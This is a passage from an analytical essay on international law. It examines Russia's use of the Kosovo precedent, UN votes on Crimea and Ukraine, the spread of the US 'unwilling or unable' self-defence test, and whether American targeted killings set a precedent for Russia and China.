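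Putin made the Kosovo argument when he met António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, in Moscow on 26 April 2022. According to the transcript, *Vladimir Putin meeting with UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres* (2022), he said he had read the International Court of Justice's documents on Kosovo himself, and that the Court had ruled that a territory exercising self-determination need not ask the central government's permission to declare sovereignty. He argued that the Donbas republics could therefore do the same, "since the precedent has been created". He said Russia could recognise them, as Western countries had recognised Kosovo, and could give them military help under Article 51 of the UN Charter once they asked for it.

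Putin asked Guterres whether he agreed. Guterres replied that the United Nations did not recognise Kosovo. "Yes, of course, but the court did", Putin said. According to Axios' *Putin defends Ukraine invasion in meeting with UN chief* (2022), he soon turned the conversation back to Mariupol, the Ukrainian port his troops had besieged.

The Court had not done this, and had not even said that Kosovo was exercising a right of self-determination. Its opinion covers only the first step of Putin's argument, the declaration of independence, and the exception for unlawful force is a problem even there. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2023 that the separatist areas had been under Russian jurisdiction since 11 May 2014, the day of their independence referendums.

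In 2014 Putin cited Kosovo to support a territorial claim and denied using force at all, but by 2022 he was citing it to justify a war. If a government can recognise a separatist group in a neighbouring country, accept its request for help and invade in its defence, all within three days, Article 51 gives states very little protection.

Both sides adapted the facts of 2008 freely. In the same conversation, Putin told Guterres that the only difference between Crimea and Kosovo was that Kosovo's parliament had decided on secession, while Crimea had held a referendum. He was right about Kosovo's parliament, which Obama had gotten wrong, but he didn't mention the Russian soldiers in Crimea.

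### The votes in the General Assembly

Russia could veto Security Council resolutions, so the best count of governments' reactions comes from the General Assembly, where every member can vote and there is no veto. Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2014 | Ukraine's territorial integrity and the Crimean referendum | 100 | 11 | 58 |
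| 2 March 2022 | The invasion of Ukraine | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 12 October 2022 | The annexation of four more Ukrainian regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |

In 2014 the UN General Assembly declared that the Crimean referendum had no validity and asked states not to recognise any change in the peninsula's status. Ten governments, among them Syria, Cuba and North Korea, joined Russia in voting against. In March 2022 only four joined it in opposing a resolution that deplored Russia's "aggression" as a violation of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Speaking to reporters in Moscow on the day he met Putin, Guterres said that, following the Assembly's resolutions, the UN regarded the invasion as a violation of Ukraine's territorial integrity (UN Global Compact, *Secretary-General's remarks at press encounter with Russian Foreign Minister*, 2022).

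The votes are a crude measure of persuasion, because none of the resolutions was about Kosovo or Iraq. China and India, both of which Putin had thanked in his Crimea speech, abstained all three times, and each had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Moscow that had nothing to do with the Court's opinion. Some of the 58 governments that abstained in 2014 may have been tired of hearing about international law from the countries that had invaded Iraq. If so, the accusation of hypocrisy won Russia some abstentions but hardly any support for its claim to Crimea. Votes also change for political reasons unrelated to these precedents. In February 2025 a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity got only 93 votes, and the United States was among the 18 countries against it, although its position on Kosovo had not changed.

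Some governments that disagreed about Kosovo voted the same way on Crimea. Spain, which refuses to recognise Kosovo, voted for Ukraine in 2014, as did Britain and France, which do recognise it. Serbia, the country with most at stake in the comparison, did not vote in 2014 and supported both resolutions in 2022, despite its friendship with Russia. It could hardly have endorsed Russia's argument, which started from the premise that Kosovo's secession from Serbia was lawful.

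## How other states took up US self-defence claims against armed groups

The United States claims that it may attack an armed group inside another country, without that country's consent, if the government there will not or cannot stop the group. Lawyers call this the "unwilling or unable" test. This argument about terrorism has had much more support than Russia's legal arguments from Kosovo, which hardly any government accepted. American allies have repeated it to the Security Council, in one case almost word for word, and as early as 2002 Russia used much the same words to threaten Georgia.

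### From harbouring terrorists to failing to stop them

The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, less than four weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in *Letter dated 7 October 2001* (2001) that al-Qaeda had the support of the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan. He blamed the attacks on the Taliban's decision to let the group use the country as a base, and said they had refused to change this policy despite every effort to persuade them. American forces were therefore attacking Taliban military installations as well as al-Qaeda's camps. Negroponte added that self-defence might require "further actions with respect to other organizations and other States".

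In the letter, Negroponte accused the Taliban of choosing to help al-Qaeda, and did not use the words "unwilling" or "unable". His argument was closer to the older law. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice had held that a state can commit an armed attack through an armed group if it sends the group or is substantially involved in sending it, but not merely by arming or supplying it. It was doubtful whether the Taliban's help met that standard, but few governments pursued the question. The Security Council's president said that members had taken note of the American and British letters, according to the text published by International Information Programs, a US government service. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the Council and the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had both signalled that self-defence justified the campaign.

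By September 2014 Islamic State (also called ISIL) held large parts of Syria and Iraq, and the United States had begun bombing it in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. In the United States' *Letter dated 23 September 2014* (2014), Samantha Power, then ambassador, wrote that a state may defend itself against a threat from another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop attackers from using its territory. Syria, she wrote, "cannot and will not" confront Islamic State's safe havens effectively. Iraq had asked for help, so her main claim was collective self-defence of Iraq. She made a separate claim for strikes on the Khorasan Group, al-Qaeda members in Syria who she said threatened the United States and its allies.

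Power's 2014 claim was much wider than Negroponte's. Negroponte had accused a government of helping the attackers, whereas Syria's government was Islamic State's enemy. Under Power's claim, a government can forfeit its legal protection against foreign bombing just because it is losing a civil war.

### What a state has to claim

Elena Chachko and Deeks, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, set out the core of the test. Combined with the ordinary rules of self-defence, it requires a state to claim that:

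1. An armed group has carried out an armed attack on it, or on a state that has asked for its help.
2. The group is operating in another country, whose government has not consented to foreign military action.
3. That government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat.
4. Force is necessary, and the amount used is proportionate.

It must also report its action to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires.

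Most of the difficulty comes from the third item, the "unwilling or unable" test. Ashley Deeks's *Unwilling or Unable* (2012) presented the test as a limit on force, since a victim state may act only if the other government will not or cannot stop the armed group. But Deeks found virtually no discussion by states or scholars of what the test requires. For example, nobody had settled how long the victim state must wait or whether it must first ask the other government to act.

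Supporters also disagree about the first item. On 24 February 2021, Mexico convened an "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal Security Council session where other states may speak and no decisions are taken. Australia, Estonia, the Netherlands and Britain said that force was lawful only against an actual or imminent attack. As Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) explains, the United States did not mention imminence. Since 2016 it has held that, once it is lawfully fighting a group, it need not assess before each strike whether another attack is imminent. The Netherlands also requires an attack to reach a certain scale, while the United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack.

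American aircraft bombed Iraqi militias in Syria the day after the meeting. In its report to the Council, the United States complained that the militias were using Syrian territory but did not suggest that they had launched attacks from it.

### Governments that used the words

Twelve years before Power, Vladimir Putin complained of territories beyond government control that were "unable or unwilling to counteract the terrorist threat". He made the statement on 11 September 2002, the first anniversary of al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, and Russia's ambassador sent it to the United Nations (Lavrov, 2002, *Letter dated 11 September 2002*). In it he threatened action over the Pankisi Gorge, a valley in Georgia where Chechen fighters had taken refuge. He reserved the right to act under Article 51 if Georgia could not secure the border, ignored the Security Council's 2001 resolution on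 terrorism and did not end raids into Russia. He asserted that people who had helped prepare the attacks on the United States were hiding in Georgia, and asked his generals for proposals on striking "reliably identified terrorist bases".

Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied in a letter that his ambassador circulated four days later (Adamia 2002, *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002*). He argued that Article 51 did not apply because Georgia had not attacked Russia, and that the fighters were mostly Russian citizens whom Russia's own army had driven across the border. He also turned the accusation against Russia, writing that its forces "could not or would not" keep their war inside Russia. The chairman of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe was "deeply disturbed" by the tension (OSCE 2002).

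Russia later narrowed its position. At the 2021 meeting its delegate accepted that a large enough terrorist attack could justify self-defence, but said that the state using force must ask for the other government's consent if that government was doing all it could against the terrorists and was open to cooperation. The delegate added that poor relations between the two states did not excuse a failure to ask. By then other states were bombing Syria, Russia's ally. In 2002 Georgia had offered to let international experts, including Russians, inspect any site.

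The best evidence of direct copying comes from Turkey, which began bombing Islamic State in Syria in July 2015, after a suicide bombing killed 32 people in the border town of Suruç. In Turkey's *Letter dated 24 July 2015* (2015), the diplomat Levent Eler wrote that the Syrian government was "neither capable of nor willing to" prevent the threat. Power had written that Islamic State used its havens for "training, planning, financing, and carrying out attacks", and Eler listed the same four activities in the same order. Both described the right of self-defence "as reflected in Article 51", and both reported "necessary and proportionate military actions". So many matches in two short letters are unlikely to be a coincidence, even though diplomats reuse stock phrases.

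Turkey was also bombing the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), its longtime enemy, in northern Iraq that week. Security Council Report (2015) noted that Eler had not mentioned those strikes. In its own letter, Syria (2015) accused Turkey of supporting terrorism and claimed that Article 51 entitled Syria to defend itself against terrorists crossing its borders.

Other members of the coalition against Islamic State also sent letters in 2015. Canada and Australia wrote that Syria was unwilling or unable to prevent the attacks. Germany instead relied on Syria's loss of effective control over the land Islamic State had occupied. Germany's argument is narrower because it would not apply to a government that controls its territory but chooses not to act.

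### Governments that only acted alike

A government can bomb an armed group abroad without endorsing the "unwilling or unable" test. Shortly before its first air strikes in Syria, France (2015) reported using military aircraft against Islamic State there. It cited Article 51 and Iraq's request for help, but did not argue that Syria was unwilling or unable to act against the group. In 2019, France said that it did not recognise self-defence against groups unconnected to any state, but described Islamic State as an exceptional "quasi-State".

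Others have come closer to the American wording. After Hezbollah attacked across the border, Israel blamed the "ineptitude and inaction of the Government of Lebanon" in *Identical letters dated 12 July 2006* (2006). Sinirlioğlu (2021), in *Letter dated 26 January 2021*, defended Turkey's operations in Iraq by citing "the absence of Iraq's ability" to deal with terrorists there, which matches the inability half of the American test. Turkey (2018) relied on Article 51 and the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions when it attacked Afrin, in northern Syria. The main target was a Kurdish militia that was Washington's chief partner against Islamic State elsewhere in the country, so a general right to strike terrorists across borders no longer served only the coalition that had promoted it.

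At the 2021 meeting, India used the "unwilling" half of the US "unwilling or unable" test. Its delegate said that "a growing number of States" accepted force against an armed group if the group had attacked repeatedly and the host state was unwilling to address the threat and was actively supporting the attack. *India's Decisive Turn on the Right of Self-Defence* (Burra 2021) calls this India's first express legal position on the subject and arguably a broader one than other states had taken. Its breadth depends on whether India requires all of these conditions or only one. If it requires all of them, as Just Security's analysis concludes, India's rule is narrower than the American one, because it does not allow force when the host government is merely weak.

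In May 2025 India bombed sites in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said Pakistan had taken no demonstrable step against terrorist infrastructure since the killings, and claimed a right to respond and pre-empt. Pakistan denied involvement and invoked Article 51 against India.

Pakistan told the 2021 meeting that it refrained from using force against armed groups in another country without its consent, apparently meaning Afghanistan. It has since bombed Afghanistan repeatedly. In February 2026 it struck what it called militant camps there, again complaining that the Taliban government had failed to act against them. Pakistan and Iran also bombed militants on each other's territory, two days apart, in January 2024.

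After Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar in September 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had done what the United States did when it pursued al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. The comparison persuaded few governments. Qatar was hosting the Hamas officials as a mediator, with American agreement, and the Security Council's members, including the United States, condemned the strike without naming Israel.

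### Counting the positions

In 2012 Deeks admitted finding no case in which a state clearly followed the "unwilling or unable" test out of a sense of legal obligation. Kevin Jon Heller stressed this in *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), but acknowledged that the United States and Britain had since endorsed the test. A few weeks earlier, in *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015), he had objected to counting Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq as supporters merely because they had attacked Islamic State in Syria.

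Qatar's statement at the 2021 meeting supports Heller's objection. Qatar defended "collective action" against terrorist groups designated by the United Nations, but did not make clear whether self-defence alone would have been enough to justify it. The meeting is the best source for such distinctions because governments were stating general rules rather than judging a particular raid. Mexico and 33 other states spoke, and Just Security's analysis sorts them as follows.

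| Position on force against armed groups without the host state's consent | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Never lawful as self-defence | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka | 4 |
| Possibly lawful where the host state has completely lost control | Austria | 1 |
| Broad right | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | 9 |
| Ambiguous | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St Vincent and the Grenadines | 7 |
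| No clear position | Armenia, Ecuador, Finland, Georgia, Iran, Ireland, Kenya, Liechtenstein, Peru, Syria, Tunisia, Ukraine, Vietnam | 13 |

Seven of the nine supporters belong to NATO. The other 159 members of the United Nations did not speak. In *Letter dated 8 March 2021*, Mexico's ambassador, de la Fuente (2021), reported that there was no common view and that most participants did not think silence should count as acceptance of a self-defence claim.

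Mexico updated the figures in a position paper that Márdero Jiménez (2025) sent to the United Nations with *Identical letters dated 10 January 2025*. The paper counts at least thirteen states that since 2014 have reported military action that, in Mexico's view, goes beyond Article 51. It cites letters from only five as examples of states embracing the doctrine: the United States, Germany, Canada, Australia and Turkey. Germany's place on the list is debatable because its wording is narrower. The paper also cites opposing statements by Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Brazil, Russia and Mexico itself.

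States are claiming self-defence more often. The Harvard catalogue compiled by Lewis and colleagues lists an average of between five and six reports a year up to 2018. Mexico found at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and the beginning of 2025, nearly twenty a year. The two counts may define a claim slightly differently. Both track how often states invoke Article 51, including against other states, so they don't measure support for the "unwilling or unable" test.

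### Copying, shared threats or older claims

Governments made similar claims long before 2001. South Africa's apartheid government said it was defending itself when it attacked guerrillas of SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, in Angola. France rejected the argument, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1981. When South African troops raided Botswana in June 1985, South Africa claimed that the African National Congress was using the country as a "jumping-off point", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Crossing borders* notes. The Security Council condemned the raid.

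In October 1985, Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis after gunmen killed three Israelis in Cyprus. Israel argued that Tunisia had knowingly sheltered the organisation. Turkey's foreign minister warned that letting Israel "get away with" the raid would amount to tacit approval of force whenever Israel thought it opportune (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records, Fortieth Year, 2611th Meeting*, 1985). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 573 (1985)* called the raid an "act of aggression". Fourteen members voted for it and the United States abstained.

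Turkey made a similar claim itself eleven years later. In its *Identical letters dated 7 October 1996* (1996), Turkey defended a "temporary danger zone" along its border with Iraq by citing "Iraq's inability to exercise control over northern Iraq", but did not mention Article 51. Turkey (1996) added in another letter that it could not "be expected to stand idle" until Iraq resumed its obligations. Iran did cite Article 51 when it fired missiles at an exiled opposition group in Iraq in April 2001, five months before al-Qaeda's attacks gave the United States its own case for self-defence.

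Turkey and Iran did not need the American example to attack their enemies abroad. Putin did not get the phrase "unable or unwilling" from Negroponte's letter, although he borrowed much else from the American campaign, including the September 11 date, the references to al-Qaeda and the Council's new resolution on terrorism. Shared threats explain some of the other claims. Most of the letters that closely follow the test's wording date from 2014 and 2015 and concern Islamic State in Syria. Canada and Australia had joined an American-led operation and needed a legal basis for it. They may have adopted the American one because it was available, which is weaker evidence of a new general rule than several states reaching the same view in unrelated conflicts.

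Other governments' reactions changed most after 2001. Denmark told the Council in 1985 that terrorism against Israelis did not justify the Tunis raid, and Australia said that the raid could not be condoned. By 2021 both supported a broad right to attack armed groups abroad, as did Turkey. Their earlier condemnation may not have rejected any such right, because the Tunis raid was unusually hard to defend. Thailand's delegate said it had killed more than sixty people and called the deaths disproportionate. But the shift is large, and the scale of al-Qaeda's attacks, American influence and the rise of Islamic State together explain it better than a new legal idea does.

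### How far the law has moved

The US claim of self-defence against armed groups is the strongest candidate for a legal precedent among modern uses of force. When it used force against Islamic State, the United States set out a rule with conditions in a formal letter, and other governments adopted it as law. Some of them repeated it in 2021, when they had no strike of their own to defend. This is close to what the International Court of Justice described in *Nicaragua*, where one state relies on a novel right and other states come to share it. By contrast, most NATO members claimed no general right to use force over Kosovo, and the United States claimed none when it struck Syria in 2017.

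In 2012 Deeks found no evidence that states acted from a sense of legal obligation, but this is also weaker evidence against a right to use force than it seems. States claiming that right need only believe that the law permits them to use force. A sense of obligation would be needed to show that the law also forbids them to strike when a host government is willing and able to act.

The lack of broad support is a more serious problem, because custom requires general acceptance. Brunnée and Toope concluded in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2018) that the test's supporters had "failed to attract consistent and widespread support". That year the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about the growing number of self-defence reports in counter-terrorism cases and asked for an open debate. Mexico has tried to hold one in a UN Charter committee,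 which works by consensus. According to Márdero Jiménez, a minority of states, all of which have invoked the doctrine, have blocked it since 2022.

Supporters of these claims can hardly count other states' silence as support. Lewis and colleagues argue for a "strong, if rebuttable, presumption" that silence alone does not amount to acceptance. Many governments never see the letters that report self-defence claims to the Security Council, and Mexico found that even the Council had not discussed ten of the letters it received in 2020 and seven of those it received in 2021.

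Mexico also relies on the International Court of Justice, but it overstates what the Court has said. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the Court said that Article 51 concerns an armed attack by one state against another. But in 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it expressly declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

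A narrower rule has much better prospects than the American one. Besides the nine states that claimed a broad right, five others (Austria, France, India, Norway and Russia) accepted in 2021 that a state may sometimes defend itself against an armed group. Only four of the states that spoke ruled this out altogether. Most of the five set conditions that would protect a host government doing its best with inadequate forces. The American version removes that protection, and removing it is the least supported part of the claim.

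## Whether US targeted killing set an example for Russia and China

The United States also used its broad view of self-defence to justify killing particular people, often with drones and sometimes far from any war. Between 2010 and 2013, two prominent lawyers and President Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser warned that other governments might follow the American example, including some with worse motives. Russia has since killed several of its enemies abroad, but it had started doing so before the American programme grew large. China once considered killing a drug trafficker with a drone. Neither country is known to have cited the American programme to defend a killing.

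### What the critics predicted

Alston (2010), in *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process*, defined a targeted killing as a state's premeditated use of lethal force against a specific person not in its custody. Alston had just finished six years as the United Nations' investigator of unlawful executions. A targeted killing can be lawful in an armed conflict if the target is a fighter. Outside armed conflict, human rights law lets a state kill only when nothing else will protect life, so killing can never be the sole aim of an operation. A state that kills someone in another country without that country's consent also needs an exception to international law's ban on the use of force.

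The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out its first credibly reported drone killing on 3 November 2002, in Yemen. Its campaign in Pakistan began in 2004 and grew slowly at first. According to *Expert Critizes Targeted Killings, US Drone Attacks* (Raja, 2010), there were more strikes in Obama's first year than in George W. Bush's eight years in office.

Alston (2010) objected in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a study for the UN Human Rights Council, that targeted killing policies blurred and stretched the law. Washington said that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", which it had not defined, and that it could pursue them into other countries in self-defence. UNAMA's *UN independent expert voices concerns over the practice of targeted killings* (2010) reports that Alston wrote "it would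 cause chaos" if other states made the same claim against people they considered terrorists. Alston (2011) predicted in *The CIA and Targeted Killings Beyond Borders* that the legal precedents would "inevitably come back to haunt the United States" when other states invoked them.

Obama's adviser John Brennan accepted part of this. In a speech at the Wilson Center on 30 April 2012, he said that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow", and that not all of them would share America's interests or its concern for human life. He thought the United States should hold itself to high standards rather than stop targeted killing, because it could not expect of others what it would not do itself. Those standards included preferring capture to killing and being highly confident of the target's identity. One contributor to Lawfare, an American website on national security law, thought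 Brennan's rules would help limit other countries' use of drones.

Rosa Brooks, a law professor who had worked at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2011, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States was "effectively handing China, Russia, and every other repressive state a playbook" (Brooks 2013, *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing*). Her example was Orlando Letelier, a Chilean exile whom agents of Chile's military government killed with a car bomb in Washington in 1976. If the killing happened today, she said, Chile would presumably call it the targeted killing of an imminent threat.

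Brooks based this on a leaked Justice Department paper from 2011. The paper treated any operational leader of al-Qaeda as an imminent threat, even without evidence of a particular plot. The United States would also decide for itself whether a host government was "unwilling or unable" to deal with that person, and a government that refused to consent to a strike would automatically count as such. Under those definitions, a state could describe the murder of nearly any exile as self-defence.

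### Why Russia and China might not need an example

One reply was that Russia and China would kill whom they liked, whatever Washington did. A government deciding whether to kill an exile has to consider how much it wants the person dead, whether it will get caught and how the host country will react. An American legal theory does little to change any of these. Soviet agents killed Leon Trotsky in Mexico in 1940 and the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera in Munich in 1959 without an American legal theory to cite. Alston's own 2010 report, as Raja summarises it, already named Russia as a state with a targeted killing policy, alongside Israel and the United States.

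This reply answers Brennan better than it answers Brooks. Brennan worried that other states would copy the strikes, which would make them a behavioural precedent. Brooks was also worried that other states would use the strikes as an excuse. A government that would have killed someone anyway may still welcome a justification that its accusers have used themselves. Testing her prediction therefore requires looking at how Russia and China explained their actions as well as at what they did.

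### Yandarbiyev and the 2006 law

On 13 February 2004, a car bomb in Doha, Qatar, killed Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, a former president of separatist Chechnya, and badly injured his teenage son. In June a Qatari court convicted two Russian intelligence officers and found that they had acted on orders from the Russian leadership. Russia denied involvement and brought the men home before the end of the year.

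The CIA's first known drone strike in Pakistan came four months after the bombing in Doha. Only the 2002 strike in Yemen was early enough that it could have served as an example. Russia had little need of one, because in 1996 it had killed another Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, with a guided missile, though inside its own borders.

Russia denied any role in the Doha bombing, though it could have defended it much as the Americans defended their own targeted killings. The United Nations had put Yandarbiyev on its al-Qaeda sanctions list in 2003, and he was living openly in a country that had not handed him over. In April 2004, while its two officers were in a Qatari jail, Russia joined Britain, Germany and others at the Security Council in condemning Israel's killing of the Hamas leader Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, according to records that Alston cites.

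Two years later, Russia created a legal basis for killing abroad. The Council of Europe's *Federal Law No. 35-FZ of 6 March 2006 on Counteraction Against Terrorism* (2006) records that parliament passed a general counter-terrorism law in February and March 2006. In the translation on Legislationline, Article 5 lets the president decide to use military and special-purpose units outside Russia against terrorism directed at the country or its citizens.

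In June 2006 insurgents in Iraq killed five Russian embassy staff, one during a kidnapping and four afterwards. Putin ordered special forces to find and destroy the killers, and parliament amended several laws to help him. The lower house approved the changes 429–0. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian parliament approves anti-terror law*, one change let the president ask the upper house to permit an operation abroad without giving it the details. JURIST's *Russia lower house passes bill authorizing anti-terror action abroad* (2006) adds that the bill let the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, operate abroad. The upper house agreed on 7 July, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Parliament Authorizes Use Of Commandos Abroad* (2006).

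By then the United States had carried out only a few known drone strikes outside Afghanistan and Iraq. Dawn reported that the head of the lower house's legislation committee told reporters his colleagues had studied terrorist attacks in Madrid, the United States and Beslan, the Russian town where more than 300 people died in a school siege in 2004. He mentioned the United States as a victim of terrorism, not as a model for killing terrorists. One Russian commentary that month complained that other countries were less particular about how they defended their citizens abroad, which is at most a vague allusion to American or Israeli practice. A Russian statement quoted by KHPG promised that the operations would be secret and would comply strictly with international law, though the secrecy would have made compliance hard for outsiders to check.

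### From London to Berlin

In November 2006, four months after the amendments, Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer and critic of Putin, died of radioactive poisoning in London. A British public inquiry concluded in 2016 that two Russians had poisoned him, probably in an FSB operation that Putin had approved. The new law may have made officials feel more secure, but it concerned terrorists. Russia denied responsibility for Litvinenko's death and never claimed to have used the law against him.

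The 2019 Berlin murder fits the critics' prediction better, because the American programme was widely known by then. On 23 August, a man on a bicycle in a Berlin park shot dead Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Georgian citizen who had fought against Russia in Chechnya. German police caught the gunman, Vadim Krasikov, within minutes. In December 2021 a Berlin court sentenced him to life in prison and found that Russian state authorities had ordered the murder.

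Russia denied this too, but Putin came close to justifying the killing. In December 2019 he called Khangoshvili a bloodthirsty fighter who had helped to organise a bombing in the Moscow metro, and said that Germany had ignored Russian requests to hand him over. The German government said it had received no extradition request. The American argument for targeted killing rests partly on similar claims, that the target is a dangerous terrorist and that the host country will not act, so a Russian lawyer could have used Putin's remarks to claim self-defence. Nobody in the Russian government did so. When Krasikov returned to Moscow in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, Putin met him at the airport, and the Kremlin then acknowledged that he worked for the FSB. It still offered no legal justification and did not cite the United States.

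Brooks's prediction about excuses holds only if the government responsible admits the killing, since it can hardly deny involvement in a murder and also call the murder lawful. According to Alston, states in the late twentieth century usually denied such allegations, and if the denial failed, they argued about the facts and seldom about the law. Russia did much the same in Doha, London and Berlin. The United States was unusual in publicly making a legal case for targeted killing, and Russia copied neither that practice nor Brennan's standards.

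In 2026, Russia passed another law on using force to defend Russians abroad. It added to the standing permission to use force outside Russia that the upper house had given the president in December 2009, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *New Law Gives Kremlin Expanded Power to Use Force to Defend Russians*. CEPA, an American think tank, compares it with the 2006 law and links it partly to Putin's risk of arrest when he travels, a risk that the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 would have made more vivid. If so, the United States influenced Russia by frightening it rather than by giving it permission to use force.

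### China and Naw Kham

In October 2011 attackers killed thirteen Chinese sailors on the Mekong River. China blamed Naw Kham, a drug trafficker from Myanmar who operated along the river. Police in Laos caught him in April 2012 and handed him over to China, which tried and executed him in March 2013. Before the execution, in February 2013, Liu Yuejin, head of the anti-drug bureau in China's public security ministry, told the newspaper *Global Times* that his officers had considered bombing Naw Kham's hideout in Myanmar with a drone carrying twenty kilograms of explosive. They dropped the plan because they had orders to take him alive.

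Unlike Russia in 2004, China made this decision when American drone strikes were common and well known. Its officers had a drone, a target hiding in a lawless border area and the deaths of Chinese citizens to avenge, but they chose international police work, with help from Laos, Myanmar and Thailand. The interview, published two months before Brooks testified, is better evidence that an available example does not decide what a government does, though it could also be a sign that American practice had made such a plan thinkable.

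This is only one case, known mainly from an official who had every reason to make his operation look good. China wanted a public trial and had neighbours willing to cooperate. It might choose differently if a target were out of their reach. China has also pursued its critics abroad by other means, as when Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong bookseller with Swedish citizenship, vanished from his holiday home in Thailand in 2015 and reappeared in Chinese custody. But it has carried out no publicly known drone killing in another country, so it has had no such killing to defend by citing the United States.

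### Whether other states accepted the strikes

Alston's fear about legal precedent does not depend on Russia or China. The law might have changed if most governments had accepted the American strikes as lawful, even though neither country made use of the precedent. Governments said little about the strikes, and some lawyers took their silence as acquiescence.

In *'Targeted killing' and the lack of acquiescence* (2019), Elisabeth Schweiger, a political scientist then at the University of York, examined more than 900 debates in the UN Security Council and the Human Rights Council. She found that most states had condemned Israel's targeted killings. They had also raised concerns about armed drones, but had not protested directly against the United States. She applied the legal conditions for acquiescence and concluded that states had not tacitly consented to targeted killing.

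One vote among the records she cites concerns Russia and China directly. In March 2014 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution calling on states to make sure that their drone strikes complied with international law. Both countries supported it, while the United States, Britain and France were among the six that voted against. If Russia and China had been hoping to use the American precedent, they might have kept quiet or tried to protect it. (The vote also gave them a cheap way to embarrass Washington, and the resolution did not stop anyone from using drones.)

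The different treatment of Israel and the United States is hard to explain as a legal opinion. A government that thought it unlawful to kill a Hamas leader with a missile would need some reason to think differently about an al-Qaeda leader. That reason might have been consent, since Yemen agreed to American strikes, Pakistan at times privately tolerated them, and a state does not violate Article 2(4) by using force with the host's permission. Or the government may have been reluctant to confront the United States. Schweiger stresses this imbalance of power and warns that lawyers who treat silence as consent risk becoming complicit in the violence of powerful states. On either explanation, silence is poor evidence that states accepted a right to kill without the host's consent. The evidence is weaker still because the CIA would neither confirm nor deny its operations.

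Ingvild Bode, a specialist in international relations, offers the critics a better argument in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023). She agrees that practices such as drone strikes have not become customary law, because they are neither uniform nor widespread and states do not consistently defend them as law. But she argues that states can change what seems normal by doing something repeatedly, even in secret, and that this can gradually lower the threshold for using force. If so, Schweiger could be right about the law and Alston could still be right to worry. Her argument is hard to test. Russia's killings look much the same before and after the American campaign, so they do not show the effect, though it may be easier to find among governments that had not killed people abroad before.

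### Soleimani and Khamenei

The critics were writing about strikes on armed groups, but on 3 January 2020 an American drone strike near Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general who ran his country's military operations abroad. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence after a series of attacks by Iran and militias it supported. Iraq, which had not consented to the strike, protested. Agnès Callamard, who then held Alston's old post at the United Nations, considered the strike unlawful and called it the first known case in which a state had invoked self-defence to justify attacking another state's official in a third country.

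American and Israeli forces went much further on 28 February 2026, when they attacked Iran and killed Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader since 1989. Khamenei commanded Iran's armed forces, so some lawyers would consider him a lawful target once a war had begun. That does not make it lawful to begin the war. If it did, any state could make it lawful to kill a rival's leader by first attacking his country.

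Russia and China objected both times. In 2020 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told his American counterpart that killing another state's official in a third country was a gross violation of international law. In 2026 Putin said that Khamenei's killers had violated both morality and international law, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, called it unacceptable to kill the leader of a sovereign country. These statements would make it awkward for either government to cite the killings as a precedent later, but Russia also objected to the Kosovo war and later used the arguments made for it.

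No government is known to have cited the killing of Soleimani or Khamenei to defend a killing of its own. The clearest appeal to an American targeted killing is still Netanyahu's, when he compared Israel's strike in Qatar to the bin Laden raid. Iran has threatened the Americans it holds responsible for Soleimani's death, and in 2022 American prosecutors charged a member of its Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder John Bolton, a former national security adviser. Iran denied the plot. If the charge is true, Iran was retaliating and did not need a precedent to do so.

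Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, is the most obvious person Russia might kill by the same reasoning. But Ukraine reported Russian attempts on his life in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. In May 2023, Dmitry Medvedev said that a drone strike on the Kremlin had left no option but to eliminate Zelensky. If Russia killed Zelensky now, it could cite the American and Israeli killing of Khamenei, but it had evidently considered assassinating Zelensky four years before Khamenei's death.

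## "You did it too" as a legal and public argument

If Russia killed Zelensky and then cited the killing of Khamenei, it would be telling the United States "you did it too", a reply known as tu quoque. International courts have almost always rejected this reply as an excuse, but in survey experiments it made Americans noticeably less willing to punish a foreign government.

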